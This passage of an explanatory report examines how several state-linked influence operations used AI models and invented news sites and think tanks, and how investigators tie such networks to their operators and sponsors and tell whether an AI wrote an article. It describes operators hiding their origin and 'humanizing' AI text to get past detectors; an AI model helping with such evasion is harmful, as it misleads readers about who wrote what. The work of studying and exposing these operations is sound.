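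The notes also link the Kremlin to a specific invented outlet. In July 2022 Gambashidze wrote that the group had changed "Russian Reliable News" to "Recent", and that the name had come from "Tabak", whom the agent takes to be Vladimir Tabak, the head of ANO Dialog. In January 2023 the participants discussed a "media cluster" of 40 to 50 websites per country.

The identification of SVK depends on his initials, his place of work and his evident authority over the others. This evidence is persuasive, particularly as Gambashidze had little reason to record false information in his own notes. The evidence about Putin is weaker. According to one note, the participants had "reported to the President about the project", which suggests Putin knew of it but doesn't show what he was told or what he approved.

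At least 13 notes list someone with the initials "SAZ", whom the agent identifies as Sofiya Zakharova, also of the Presidential Administration. The leaked chats that gnidaproject examined for its work on Storm-1516 appear to come from her account. The FBI and the leaker seem to have obtained their material separately, so each set of material makes the other more credible.

SDA's files also contain plans that researchers could not have learned about from websites. "The Good Old U.S.A. Project", begun in autumn 2023, was meant to persuade Americans that their government should spend money at home instead of in Ukraine, and included messages for voters in six swing states. Another plan called for 200 Twitter accounts, four in each state. In each state, two accounts would be active, in the name of an invented person who represented a "community of local activists", and two would stay dormant.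 A third plan proposed a media project for Israel that was also meant to influence Jewish voters in the United States.

These were proposals, and a contractor may write many that nobody funds. The translation invoices and Meta's advertising records show that SDA and its partners carried out some of their ideas, but the affidavit's only evidence about the 200 accounts is the plan itself.

### What the contractors' own claims are worth

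In one of several descriptions of its success in the files, SDA claimed that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project", and listed 15 publications by governments, companies and newspapers that had exposed Doppelganger. The list helps attribute Doppelganger to SDA, because the company was claiming the exposed operation as its own work. But it shows only that investigators had noticed the project, not that voters had. SDA included Recorded Future's report on Election Watch, although a Recorded Future analyst had told CyberScoop that the reach of the AI-generated content was "negligible".

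Other documents included targets that SDA could meet without persuading anyone. One target was 1,000 comments per country per day, or 60,000 a month for France and Germany together, to be posted from accounts that SDA controlled. OpenAI found that typical Doppelganger posts on X had about 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which suggests that fake accounts shared them. A client who saw only the number of shares would have been badly misled.

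SDA's forecasts were also optimistic. It proposed a Ukrainian news portal with 90 per cent of its content reprinted from other sources, and promised more than 30,000 readers a day and more than 25 million views in six months. If the site had 30,000 daily readers from the start, each would have had to open between four and five pages a day to reach that total.

SDA also produced dashboards of public opinion, but a drop in support for Ukraine on them wouldn't show that SDA's comments had caused it. Support might also fall because of energy prices or a bad month at the front.

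SDA's admissions of failure are more believable, since it had no obvious reason to invent them. The document that set the comment targets warned against using comments to spread links to its fake outlets, including RRN, the clones and the "media swarm", because social networks treated mass posting of such links as spam, deleted the comments and exposed the sites.

### Stop News

There is much less evidence about who sponsored a second Russian operation. In October 2024 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote for websites that posed as news outlets in Britain and Africa. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2024) lists four domains, including those of Newstop Africa and British Talks. The users generated long articles in English and French, comments for X, and many brightly coloured images. British Talks seems to have published only harmless articles on news and culture, while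 another site mixed such articles with criticism of Ukraine.

OpenAI began with clues from a Meta report. Its own records then showed that the websites' operators were also generating advertising text for a renovation company in St Petersburg and replies to customer reviews of another local business. This work was not visible on the websites. OpenAI concluded that the activity was consistent with the work of a marketing company, but didn't name the company or its client.

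AFP's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts* reports that French investigators at VIGINUM later concluded that a web marketing company "likely" ran the outlets as a subcontractor for African Initiative, a Moscow news agency that operates openly in Africa. VIGINUM also thought that Russian intelligence services likely directed the agency's activities. VIGINUM worked on the June 2025 report with the EU's diplomatic service and the British Foreign Office, according to EEAS's *African initiative* (2025). Euronews (2025) noted that some of the people who run the agency reportedly have intelligence connections, and others used to belong to the Wagner mercenary group.

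The claim that Russian intelligence was behind British Talks therefore depends on two judgements: that African Initiative hired the marketing company, and that the intelligence services directed African Initiative. Each is only likely, so the whole claim is less certain than either.

OpenAI's records of Stop News showed what the operators asked ChatGPT to write, but not how their text got onto other organisations' websites. The operation's sites appeared to have "information partnerships" with real organisations, including a church in Yorkshire and a school in Wales, which seemed to announce the arrangements on their own websites. Largely for this reason, OpenAI put the operation in Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's impact from 1 to 6. VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws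 to add pages to the organisations' websites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) lowered the rating to Category 2.

AFP reported that the sites seemed to have been inactive since December 2024, but during 2025 OpenAI found people writing for the same outlets again. They now used ChatGPT mainly for text, including scripts for videos in which an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia's role in Africa. Sometimes they divided a Russian script into pairs of sentences and asked ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video model. OpenAI could match the finished scenes to these prompts but couldn't tell which model had made the scenes.

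The users were also still doing commercial work, including advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. A company with such varied customers could run a pro-Russian news site without sharing the Russian government's politics.

### STOIC

OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) attributes a network of accounts and websites to STOIC, an Israeli firm that manages political campaigns. The operators used OpenAI's models to write web articles and social media comments, and to invent people with biographies based on age, gender and location.

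Their fake institutions were activist groups, not newspapers. They presented four websites as belonging to groups concerned with the war in Gaza and relations between Jews and Muslims. One had the address uc4canada.com, and another was named The Good Samaritan. An invented campaign group has an advantage over an invented newspaper because readers don't expect it to publish daily or be impartial.

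Different parts of the operation accused Canadian Muslims of extremism, attacked Qatar's investments in the United States and praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation. In May 2024 the operators began commenting on India, criticising the ruling party and supporting the opposition. OpenAI stopped some of this work within 24 hours. The operators sometimes reused accounts, so one that had posted about Canada might post about India a few days later.

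This variety suggests a firm with several clients, or one trying to attract more, but OpenAI didn't identify any clients. It also didn't explain how it knew the users worked for STOIC. Outside researchers had helped to find the network, and DFRLab had already identified some of its accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X. Meta and X had disabled many of them by the time OpenAI published its case study. This outside work is better evidence that the accounts belonged to one network than that STOIC ran it.

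The operators made careless mistakes even though they used AI. They gave several invented people the same computer-generated face, and sometimes two of these people replied to the same post.

### GLASSBRIDGE

GLASSBRIDGE is Google's name for a much larger group of fake news sites run by Chinese public-relations firms. In November 2024 Google named three of the four firms: Shanghai Haixun Technology, Shenzhen Bowen Media, and Shenzhen Haimai Yunxiang Media, which Google associates with a service called Times Newswire. Google couldn't identify the fourth and tracked it as DurinBridge, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deindexes Chinese Propaganda Network*. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign* reports that Google had blocked more than 1,000 of the firms' sites since 2022.

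The sites posed as independent outlets from dozens of countries but published much the same content. Some came from press releases or the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and some was original material about subjects such as China's territorial claims. None of these accounts of Google's findings attributes the text to AI. GLASSBRIDGE shows that an operator can fill hundreds of fake newspapers by copying text, the method DC Weekly used before September 2023.

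Researchers had linked many of the sites to Haixun before Google's report. Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra (2022) connected at least 72 suspected fake outlets in 11 languages to the firm's infrastructure in *Pro-PRC "HaiEnergy" Information Operations Campaign Leverages Infrastructure from Public Relations Firm*. The evidence in RSIS's *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024), a Singaporean study, includes a single source for the sites' images and an IP address that seemed to belong to a server in Hong Kong. Haixun's company registration lists Zhu Haisong as a shareholder and manager. In November 2023, South Korean investigators exposed Haimai's role, according to IRSEM (2025), a French military research institute.

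These firms also offered services that looked legitimate. Google analyst Vanessa Molter described them in Taiwan News as digital PR companies offering "newswire, syndication, and marketing services". A newswire distributes press releases to many outlets. Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services* that the operators behind Haixun's network used such services to place their material on the websites of real American news outlets.

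According to The Record, Google thought a link to the Chinese government was likely because the sites had consistent content, similar behaviour and pro-Beijing messages, and because the firms were connected. Google couldn't confirm who was in charge. Dobberstein reports in The Register that Google judged all four firms to be working for the same customer, who had outsourced the propaganda.

The evidence suggests a shared customer, but some of it has other possible explanations. Firms that syndicate press releases may carry the same ones because they trade content with each other. A firm that needs cheap filler for hundreds of websites may also reprint state media, which a Chinese company can do with little political risk. These explanations work less well for the original articles about territorial disputes, which a press-release business has no obvious commercial reason to write.

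### Identifying the operator and the sponsor

| Case and main records | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger: FBI records and SDA's files | SDA, Structura and ANO Dialog | Presidential Administration, mainly from meeting notes |
| Stop News: OpenAI's records, then VIGINUM's investigation | An unnamed marketing company | Likely African Initiative; Russian intelligence likely directed the agency |
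| STOIC: OpenAI's records | STOIC | Not named by OpenAI |
| GLASSBRIDGE: Google's findings and technical traces | Four PR firms, one unidentified | Likely a shared customer linked to the Chinese government |

The affidavit has the widest range of evidence because the FBI could combine records that no single company holds. OpenAI could see the accounts that produced text for RRN, but the FBI needed Google's cookie data to connect one of them to the email accounts of a dozen other outlets. But the agent chose which facts to include and had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at a trial. Some of the Russian text was machine-translated, and the agent identified many of the people from initials and first names.

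Internal files remain the best source for identifying a network's sponsor, and another leak shows how much detail they can contain. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* describes a Russian influence network called "the Company", which had a budget of 7.3 million euros for ten months of 2024 and reportedly employed 98 people by May of that year. Journalists learned of its links to Russia's foreign intelligence service from 76 internal documents, according to Forbidden Stories. An AI company would not see this kind of information unless an employee of the network entered it into a chatbot. Its records are more useful for identifying the operator's methods and other work.

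Graphika's *Glass Onion*, a study of Chinese firms that run deceptive websites, found that the firms had contracts with organisations linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Graphika couldn't determine whether those organisations knew that the sites were deceptive. They might have paid for publicity without asking how the firms would provide it. Gambashidze's notes make that explanation much less likely in his case, because they record officials discussing the fakes with the contractor.

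## How have invented think tanks been used and exposed?

The best-documented AI-assisted networks of 2024 posed as invented news outlets. Detailed cases of fake think tanks that used AI date mostly from 2026. A fake think tank has some advantages over a fake newspaper. Readers don't expect it to publish every day, and it can offer real newspapers free articles by apparent experts, which they often want. In 2024 Russian operators also used an older kind of front, a real organisation that misrepresented its purpose.

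### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

The Foundation to Battle Injustice describes itself as a human rights group, and its English initials recall those of the American FBI. Denver7, a Colorado television station, reported that archived pages of the foundation's website name the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin as its founder. Wahlstrom, Mainor and Kapellmann Zafra found in *Life After Death?* (2024) that influence campaigns linked to him continued after his death in 2023.

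The Foundation made its own accusations and helped spread those of others. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, links it to a campaign that accused French soldiers of kidnapping children from Niger after the 2023 coup. The EU has sanctioned the Foundation and the BRICS Journalists Association, which Prigozhin also created. Both helped spread stories meant to turn Western audiences against Ukraine, according to Defense One (2024), which summarised research from Clemson University. In the months before the American election, several groups in this network switched from attacking the Ukrainian government to attacking Kamala Harris. A rights group is useful for such campaigns because people expect it to accuse governments of abuses, and outlets that repeat its accusations can credit a human rights foundation without mentioning Prigozhin.

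In *Writers of the Storm*, Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024) call Storm-1516 "tightly connected" to the Foundation and argue that the two behave too similarly for coincidence or shared aims to explain. Recorded Future had found only that CopyCop's websites promoted the Foundation. Clemson's finding gives some support to Microsoft's view that Storm-1516 grew out of Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency, because the Foundation also has ties to the agency, as Poynter notes. But a close connection doesn't show which of the two took the lead.

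### Operation No Bell

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a ChatGPT account that someone, probably in Russia, had used to write long commentary articles about African politics. OpenAI's investigation began with a lead from Meta. The user usually prompted in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions from a person described as the user's manager, including detailed comments on drafts. One article argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team, so OpenAI named the operation "No Bell".

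Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin. His biography listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen and a post at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found his byline on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he existed. OpenAI didn't say that ChatGPT wrote all 53, so another model or a person may have written some of them.

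Code for Africa, a network of data journalists and investigators, followed up OpenAI's findings. *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026), published in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, reports that the investigators confirmed 42 of the articles, which at least 27 websites in eight African countries had run a total of 77 times. Independent Media, South Africa's third-largest media group, ran 45 of the 77 on its platforms. Microsoft's news portal MSN also carried at least nine Godsin articles, all from Independent Media. One of the articles Code for Africa examined dates from September 2024, so the invented expert's byline was already in use that year, though nobody has shown that AI wrote the early pieces.

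The investigators say that fake think-tank websites also amplified the articles, but Vanguard's account doesn't name the sites. The mention of a think tank in Godsin's biography is better documented, and it gave editors a reason to treat an unknown writer as an expert.

One article shows how a false expert could help at a later stage of narrative laundering. On 18 September 2025 the South African news site IOL published an article under Godsin's byline that blamed the British campaign group Crisis Action for protests in South Africa. Two weeks later the Strategic Culture Foundation, a site that the US State Department has linked to the Russian government, republished it, so the site's readers saw an argument that had first appeared in a South African outlet. Vanguard calls this republication "the smoking gun" for outside amplification. It does show amplification, but the Russian-linked site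 could have copied the article because it suited its purposes.

Another Godsin article claimed that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town. Independent Media published it on 25 September 2025 and had to retract it eight days later. The story had already spread, and a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers made a video about it.

Godsin's credentials may not have mattered much to some of the outlets. Thirteen of the 27 websites had appeared in earlier investigations of foreign influence, and nine of those were actively pro-Russian. *The South African*, a news site with a politically neutral reputation, labelled its Godsin article as partner content but put its own campaign manager's name on it. After the exposure, it promised tighter control over "paid content". If someone paid to place the article, as seems to have happened with the Cartier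 story in Nigeria, the editors had less reason to ask who Godsin was. Vanguard had also published him, and removed his articles after Code for Africa contacted it.

Nobody has firmly identified the sponsor. Several Godsin articles appeared within days of similar pieces by African Initiative, the Moscow news agency that French investigators had connected with Stop News. On 16 March 2025, for instance, the agency reported an American ultimatum to South Africa's ambassador, and two days later *African Times* published a Godsin article on the ambassador's expulsion. Any sympathetic columnist who read African Initiative could have produced the same pattern. The manager's instructions in Russian are better evidence that the writer worked for an organisation, but they don't show which one.

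### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute was a much more elaborate front. Its creators called it an "expert community", gave it a street address in Israel and listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that users very likely in Russia had been promoting it with ChatGPT. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its service in Russia. They wrote their prompts in Russian and told the model to remove linguistic clues to their nationality.

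The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram that advertised the institute's articles. They also used it to write replies to real Substack users, usually with a request to follow the institute's channel. One operator generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), which criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

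The institute's apparent authority came mostly from plagiarism. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from texts published elsewhere. OpenAI didn't explain how it chose the sample, and the figure doesn't cover the institute's country reports. In one case, the operators took an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor that Yunas Samad of Bradford University had written for Cambridge University Press and attributed it to a professor at Nottingham.

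OpenAI thinks the operators wanted to hide where such articles came from, but some of the false names may just be mistakes. The site attributed a Migration Policy Institute article to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and described her as an expert at that institute. One of the real authors was Kate Hooper. The operators, or a program they used, may have confused the two names and then found a photograph of the wrong person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that they changed the name to Hooper's after OpenAI's report.

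Other articles seem to have been translated from a Slavic language. One called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call them the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". A machine translator had probably left the word untranslated.

OpenAI says its models didn't write the articles or country reports on the site. Another company's model could have been used, but the copied articles needed no model. AI may have had a larger role elsewhere in the campaign. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the operators often used AI-generated profile pictures and videos of invented people speaking to the camera. She adds that, according to Meta, they tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting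 sites.

The institute's most original product was its "sovereignty index", which rated countries' independence. OpenAI found that the operators used it to praise Russia and disparage Western countries. An index can make a political opinion look like a measurement, and its operators can publish a new ranking whenever they want attention. This index could also score America highly. In one report, Trump arrived in Beijing with the highest sovereignty score in the world, then gave some of that independence away during the visit. The high starting score made it possible to present an ordinary diplomatic trip as a loss.

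The operators' posts drew little attention, but they exposed the rest of the operation. OpenAI first investigated AI-generated comments, then followed them to the website. It might never have looked at the institute if the operators had written their own advertisements.

It is still unclear who runs the institute. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented it at conferences and in article submissions, but couldn't determine how they were connected with the operators in Russia. These people may have participated knowingly, or they may have believed the organisation was genuine when they joined. The institute denied that it was fake. In a statement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, it argued that third parties using its publications was not evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose".

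That objection is reasonable for part of the case, because people in Russia could promote an Israeli institute without running it. But the objection doesn't explain the copied articles, and nobody signed the statement. Brandt notes that the institute also lists no founder or leader.

### The Hanover Institute

Like the Burke Institute, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy was fake, but its sponsor was on the public record. Between 6 and 14 August 2026, its website published 124 unsigned reports totalling more than 560,000 words, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Nearly all the headlines were questions about Israel, Gaza or antisemitism, apparently so that chatbots would find and cite the answers.

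AI probably wrote most of the text. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* tested 12 reports with the detection program GPTZero, which flagged all of them, 11 with high confidence. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reported that another detector, Pangram, rated three reports as entirely AI-written apart from their bibliographies. Detectors make mistakes, but the site also dates 73 long reports to 12 and 13 August, and few human staffs could write that many in two days.

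The reports were less crude than this pace suggests. Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) found that 19 of the 36 YouTube videos presented a disputed claim as fact. It counted 30 such claims that fitted the Palestinian account and 19 that fitted the Israeli one. The method section disclosed that an AI model had coded the transcripts but didn't mention any use of AI in writing the report. Another report called the evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents weak, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had promoted a similar theory. The slant was clearer in the recurring caveats. The Guardian counted 20 reports that answered accusations of genocide or apartheid by stating that no court had reached a verdict.

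#### How the funding became known

Journalists learned who was paying from filings under an American law that requires people to register if they work to influence the public for a foreign government. Piro, a New York media company, registered on 2 June 2026. Its filing, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), identifies its client as Havas Media Germany, acting for the Israeli government's advertising agency, LaPam. On 7 August Piro began filing Hanover reports as material it distributed for LaPam. Each report had a footer naming all three organisations. Politico reported on the filings first, and other journalists then examined the site.

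The filings don't show what Hanover cost. Responsible Statecraft wrote that Piro had received $900,000 for its work, but the work order for that sum doesn't mention Hanover. It describes a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" that consisted largely of video, with $400,000 for production costs. The Jerusalem Post found a second order, for a $100,000 "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. This fits a website of reports much better, but the order doesn't name Hanover either. The Jerusalem Post also notes that the filings give the value of the contracts but don't prove that Piro was paid in full.

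Journalists found another clue in a standard text file on the site. It belonged to Res, a platform that helps businesses get chatbots to cite them, and the Guardian archived it on 13 August, before someone replaced it. Res's founder, Hai Tran, had registered in July as Piro's "digital strategist" for the Israeli account. There is no record in the filings of Tran working on Hanover, but the file shows that whoever built the site used his company's platform.

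#### Does Hanover count as covert?

Hanover wasn't covert once its footer named the Israeli agency. The Jerusalem Post reported that the site also described itself as government-funded and said it therefore didn't call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". The Burke Institute's operators made no comparable disclosure.

According to the site's funding page, an earlier version said the institute had no external funding, which "was true when it was written". That could be correct. Some Hanover reports are dated late June, and The Jerusalem Post dates the $100,000 order to 20 July, although 404 Media gives 20 June. But the first order dates from 30 April, and only the dates on the site indicate that the reports were written in June. Without a dated copy of the earlier page, outsiders can't tell whether the claim was ever false.

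Many readers never scroll down to a disclosure in the footer, and a chatbot can repeat a report's conclusion without it. The chain of payments was also less visible than the footer suggests. Havas's American subsidiary used to report what it received for Israeli government work, but it ended its registration on 31 October 2025. A week earlier, the German company had begun to pay American contractors directly, and it didn't have to file because it was a foreign client. Each contractor disclosed its own contract, but no single filing showed the whole campaign.

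The Israeli Foreign Ministry says the state doesn't conduct influence operations in the United States and carefully follows American law. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the firm was hired to publish accurate, sourced facts. There is a similar dispute about other Israeli-funded websites run by former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* calls that effort relatively transparent but quotes a lobbying expert who considers it "anything but normal lobbying activity".

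Hanover is best described as a fake institution with a disclosed sponsor. By early August at the latest, its operators were telling readers who was paying for it, but they still presented a publicity contract as a research institute.

### Checking whether an institution is real

The quickest test of an institute is to ask the people it claims are affiliated with it. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the Burke Institute, which listed her as an expert. The list also included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Brandt reports that none of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. A forgotten email or a clerical error could explain one denial, but not plausibly several. Two others on the list, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, died before the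 institute was founded, so they can't have agreed to join it.

Researchers can check an invented expert's CV with the universities it lists. According to Vanguard, the University of Oslo told Code for Africa that it doesn't offer the master's degree in Godsin's biography and could find no current or former student of that name. OpenAI had searched Bergen's library and a national research database for him without success, though this was weaker evidence because catalogues are sometimes incomplete. Investigators also searched for his photograph and found it on a legal networking site, where it belonged to a law student in St Petersburg who may not have known that anyone was using it.

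Searching for distinctive sentences exposes copied work, as it did with the Burke Institute. The same search would have found little at Hanover, where the wording was new and the sources were real. Readers there had to check whether the sources were relevant to the subject. The Guardian found that Hanover cited one study of antisemitic Facebook comments in Britain, France and Germany 454 times, including in reports on land registration and the death toll in Gaza.

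Addresses and registration dates are easy to check, but researchers can misread them. A Sudanese organisation with the same name as Godsin's supposed employer does have a website. When Code for Africa tried to contact it, an email bounced, the contact form didn't work and nobody answered messages on Facebook. The website gives 2022 as the founding year, but the domain registration dates only from 2025. This looks suspicious, yet a small organisation in a country at war could have innocent reasons for setting up a website late and neglecting it. Godsin's operators may have created the organisation or just borrowed its name.

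The dates reveal more about the Burke Institute, which claimed a large body of experts within months of appearing. Its domain dates from February 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and found nothing published there before October. OpenAI's sample included articles dated September, which the archive may have missed or the operators may have backdated.

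Company registers can show whether an institute legally exists. The Guardian could find no legal entity called the Hanover Institute anywhere, and no physical address for it. The site's terms of use apply the law of the state where the institute "is established" but do not name the state. Piro, by contrast, appears in New York's company records, a copy of which is on file with the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). It has existed since 2010 and has a named chief executive. Unsigned work is weaker evidence that an institute is invented, because some genuine organisations also publish it. Hanover defended its anonymity as normal for institutional publishers and as protection against harassment.

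Funding filings can identify a sponsor directly, but only if somebody files them. An operator who illegally fails to file looks the same in the register as an institute with no foreign money. Most of these checks would also not have exposed the Foundation to Battle Injustice, whose own website had named its founder. Clemson's researchers had to compare its behaviour with Storm-1516's to show its purpose.

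## How can investigators show that AI wrote an article, and which model?

The best evidence that AI wrote an article is usually a prompt leak, which is part of the instructions to an LLM, or the model's comments on them, that the operators forgot to delete before publishing. A reporter would have no reason to end a story with a note confirming that it follows an instruction not to mention Fox News, for example. One leak is therefore enough to show that an LLM produced at least part of an article. Most articles contain no leak, so investigators need other methods for those.

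### Prompt leaks

On 3 October 2023, DC Weekly published a story about an execution in Florida that ended with a note saying it had been "written without any mention of Fox News", in line with "the given instructions". Linvill and Warren estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of the site's stories contained instructions like these. They attributed the rest to an LLM because the stories resembled one another and Fox's. That inference is sound, but it isn't based on direct evidence about each story.

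Leaks also show that the model sometimes didn't follow its instructions. An October 2023 article about explosions in Ukraine ended with a note that it "does not follow the biased preferences mentioned in the initial instructions". Other notes stated only that an article was impartial, so Linvill and Warren couldn't tell whether the operators had asked for a neutral article or the model hadn't followed instructions to write a biased one.

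The DC Weekly notes are mostly the model's paraphrases of its instructions. On Great British Geopolitics, Recorded Future found an actual prompt in more than 90 articles, beginning "Please rewrite this article taking a conservative stance". All of these articles came from the site's two French sources, so Recorded Future thinks the operators wrote a separate prompt for each source. The repeated mistake also suggests that a program published the articles and nobody read them first.

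Leaked instructions can also connect articles. Instructions in a leak that Recorded Future published in May 2024 favour and oppose nearly the same subjects as DC Weekly's, with Russia and Robert F. Kennedy Jr added to those favoured. The operators probably kept one standard prompt and updated it.

A leak is less reliable when the model describes itself. A DC Weekly article about Senator Tammy Baldwin ended with a note that it had been "generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News. LLMs often misstate their own name or version because they learn such phrases from their training text, and this note reads like a stock disclaimer. It is excellent evidence that an LLM wrote the article, but only modest evidence that the LLM was OpenAI's. Recorded Future judged the use of OpenAI's models "very likely" in 2024, partly because of phrases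 such as "an AI language model". ChatGPT used that phrase constantly, but so did other companies' models.

### Matching articles to their sources

If an article contains no leak, investigators can look for the story it came from. They usually start by searching for other pages with the same picture, since the operators tend to keep the original one. Then they compare the facts, the dates and finally the wording. On the day DC Weekly reported the Florida execution, Fox News ran a story with the same photograph and the same facts in different words.

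One shared photograph proves little, because many newspapers buy pictures from the same agencies. The repeated same-day matches between DC Weekly and Fox News were much more distinctive.

File names can reveal a source that the operators wanted to hide. Recorded Future found Cyrillic letters in the names of image files on The Boston Times and traced them to headlines from Gazeta.ru, a Russian news site. Linvill and Warren had already traced Russian file names on DC Weekly to their original pages. A real Boston newspaper might occasionally use a picture from a Russian site, but it would have no reason to do so regularly and leave the Russian headline in the file name.

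A 16 March 2024 article in the Miami Chronicle, which posed as a Florida newspaper, combines both kinds of evidence. It reported that outdated NATO weapons were failing Ukraine and credited the claim to *The National Interest*, an American magazine. Its picture and content came from a Gazeta.ru article published that day, but readers saw no sign of the Russian source. The text ended with a note from the model that it had written the summary "in a conservative tone, as requested by the user".

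Source matching shows that somebody copied and reworded a story, but a person could have done that. Doppelganger's contractors, for example, paid for translations. The case for AI at DC Weekly is stronger because the site published more than a hundred reworded stories a day and some contained leaks. Once investigators have the original, they can also see what the rewriting added, which is how Linvill and Warren identified the cynical remarks in the Fox stories.

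### What AI-text detectors can show

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. GPTZero, one of the best known, originally measured how predictable a text was to a language model, since LLMs tend to produce more predictable words than people do. Linvill and Warren ran it on DC Weekly's "About Us" page, and it rated all 17 sentences as AI-written with more than 90 per cent confidence.

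Detectors now do very well on easy cases. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on 200 human texts that included news articles. Neither mistook any of these for AI writing, and both caught every unaltered text from three recent LLMs. With only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, which would matter to someone checking thousands of articles.

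The results also depend on what counts as a positive. GPTZero labels each text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false positives among essays labelled "AI". When the researchers also counted "Mixed" essays and accepted low-confidence results, the false positive rate rose about tenfold. A journalist who reports that GPTZero "flagged" an article should give the label and the confidence level.

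Detectors are less reliable on edited text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on the abstracts of scientific papers. Neither flagged any originals from 2013 to 2015, which predate ChatGPT. After an LLM had lightly edited human-written abstracts, GPTZero flagged 38 per cent of the older ones and 49 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025, while Pangram flagged 64 and 80 per cent. The edited abstracts did contain some AI wording, so a flag can mean that AI edited a text rather than wrote it. When the researchers "humanized" AI text by rewording it to seem human, the detectors missed more than 96 per cent of it. An operator who already uses an LLM to reword news could easily add that step.

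Error rates also go out of date. *Raidar* (Mao, Vondrick and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPTZero scored only about 50 out of 100 on news paragraphs. The measure, called F1, combines the share of AI texts a detector finds with the share of its accusations that are right. Investigators can't infer much about the current version from that score, or about a check made in 2023 from a perfect score in 2026.

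Even if a detector correctly flags an article as AI-written, the article may not come from a covert operation, because real newspapers use AI too. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. The team included staff from Pangram's maker. Pangram labelled 9.1 per cent of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 1.7 per cent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones, the kind that fake newspapers usually imitate. Only 7 of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed any use of AI, so it isn't unusual for real newspapers to leave it undisclosed.

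Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labeled human-written and half AI-generated. The two programs disagreed on about 118. Nearly all of these were articles that Pangram had labeled AI-generated, perhaps because the programs treat mixed text differently.

Translation makes detection even harder. When the researchers used an LLM to translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, Pangram's AI scores fell by an average of 13 per cent. Translation was much more likely to hide AI use than to produce a false alarm. So when a network translates much of its material, a low score on a French or German article is weak evidence that a person wrote it.

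AI detectors are more useful for judging a whole site than a single article. An unknown local news site could easily be real even if Pangram flagged one of its stories. If Pangram flagged every story, the site would look very different from the average American newspaper, though that still wouldn't show who ran it.

### A study of 2,646 French articles

In *Propaganda Forensics* (August 2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to reconstruct how an influence operation used AI. Using lists from VIGINUM and Recorded Future, they collected 2,646 articles dated December 2024 to December 2025 from 84 French-language CopyCop sites. Many sites were going offline during the collection, so the researchers took whatever they could still reach. The sample is therefore large but not random, with a median of 25 articles per site.

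For comparison, the researchers used 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the same 12 months. The French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France supplied them. CopyCop had imitated the group's main newspaper, *Ouest-France*.

Icard and colleagues asked an LLM, Qwen3.6, to read every CopyCop article and look for leaks. It found them in 238 articles, about 9 per cent of the collection, spread across 50 of the 84 sites.

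| Type of leak | Articles | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
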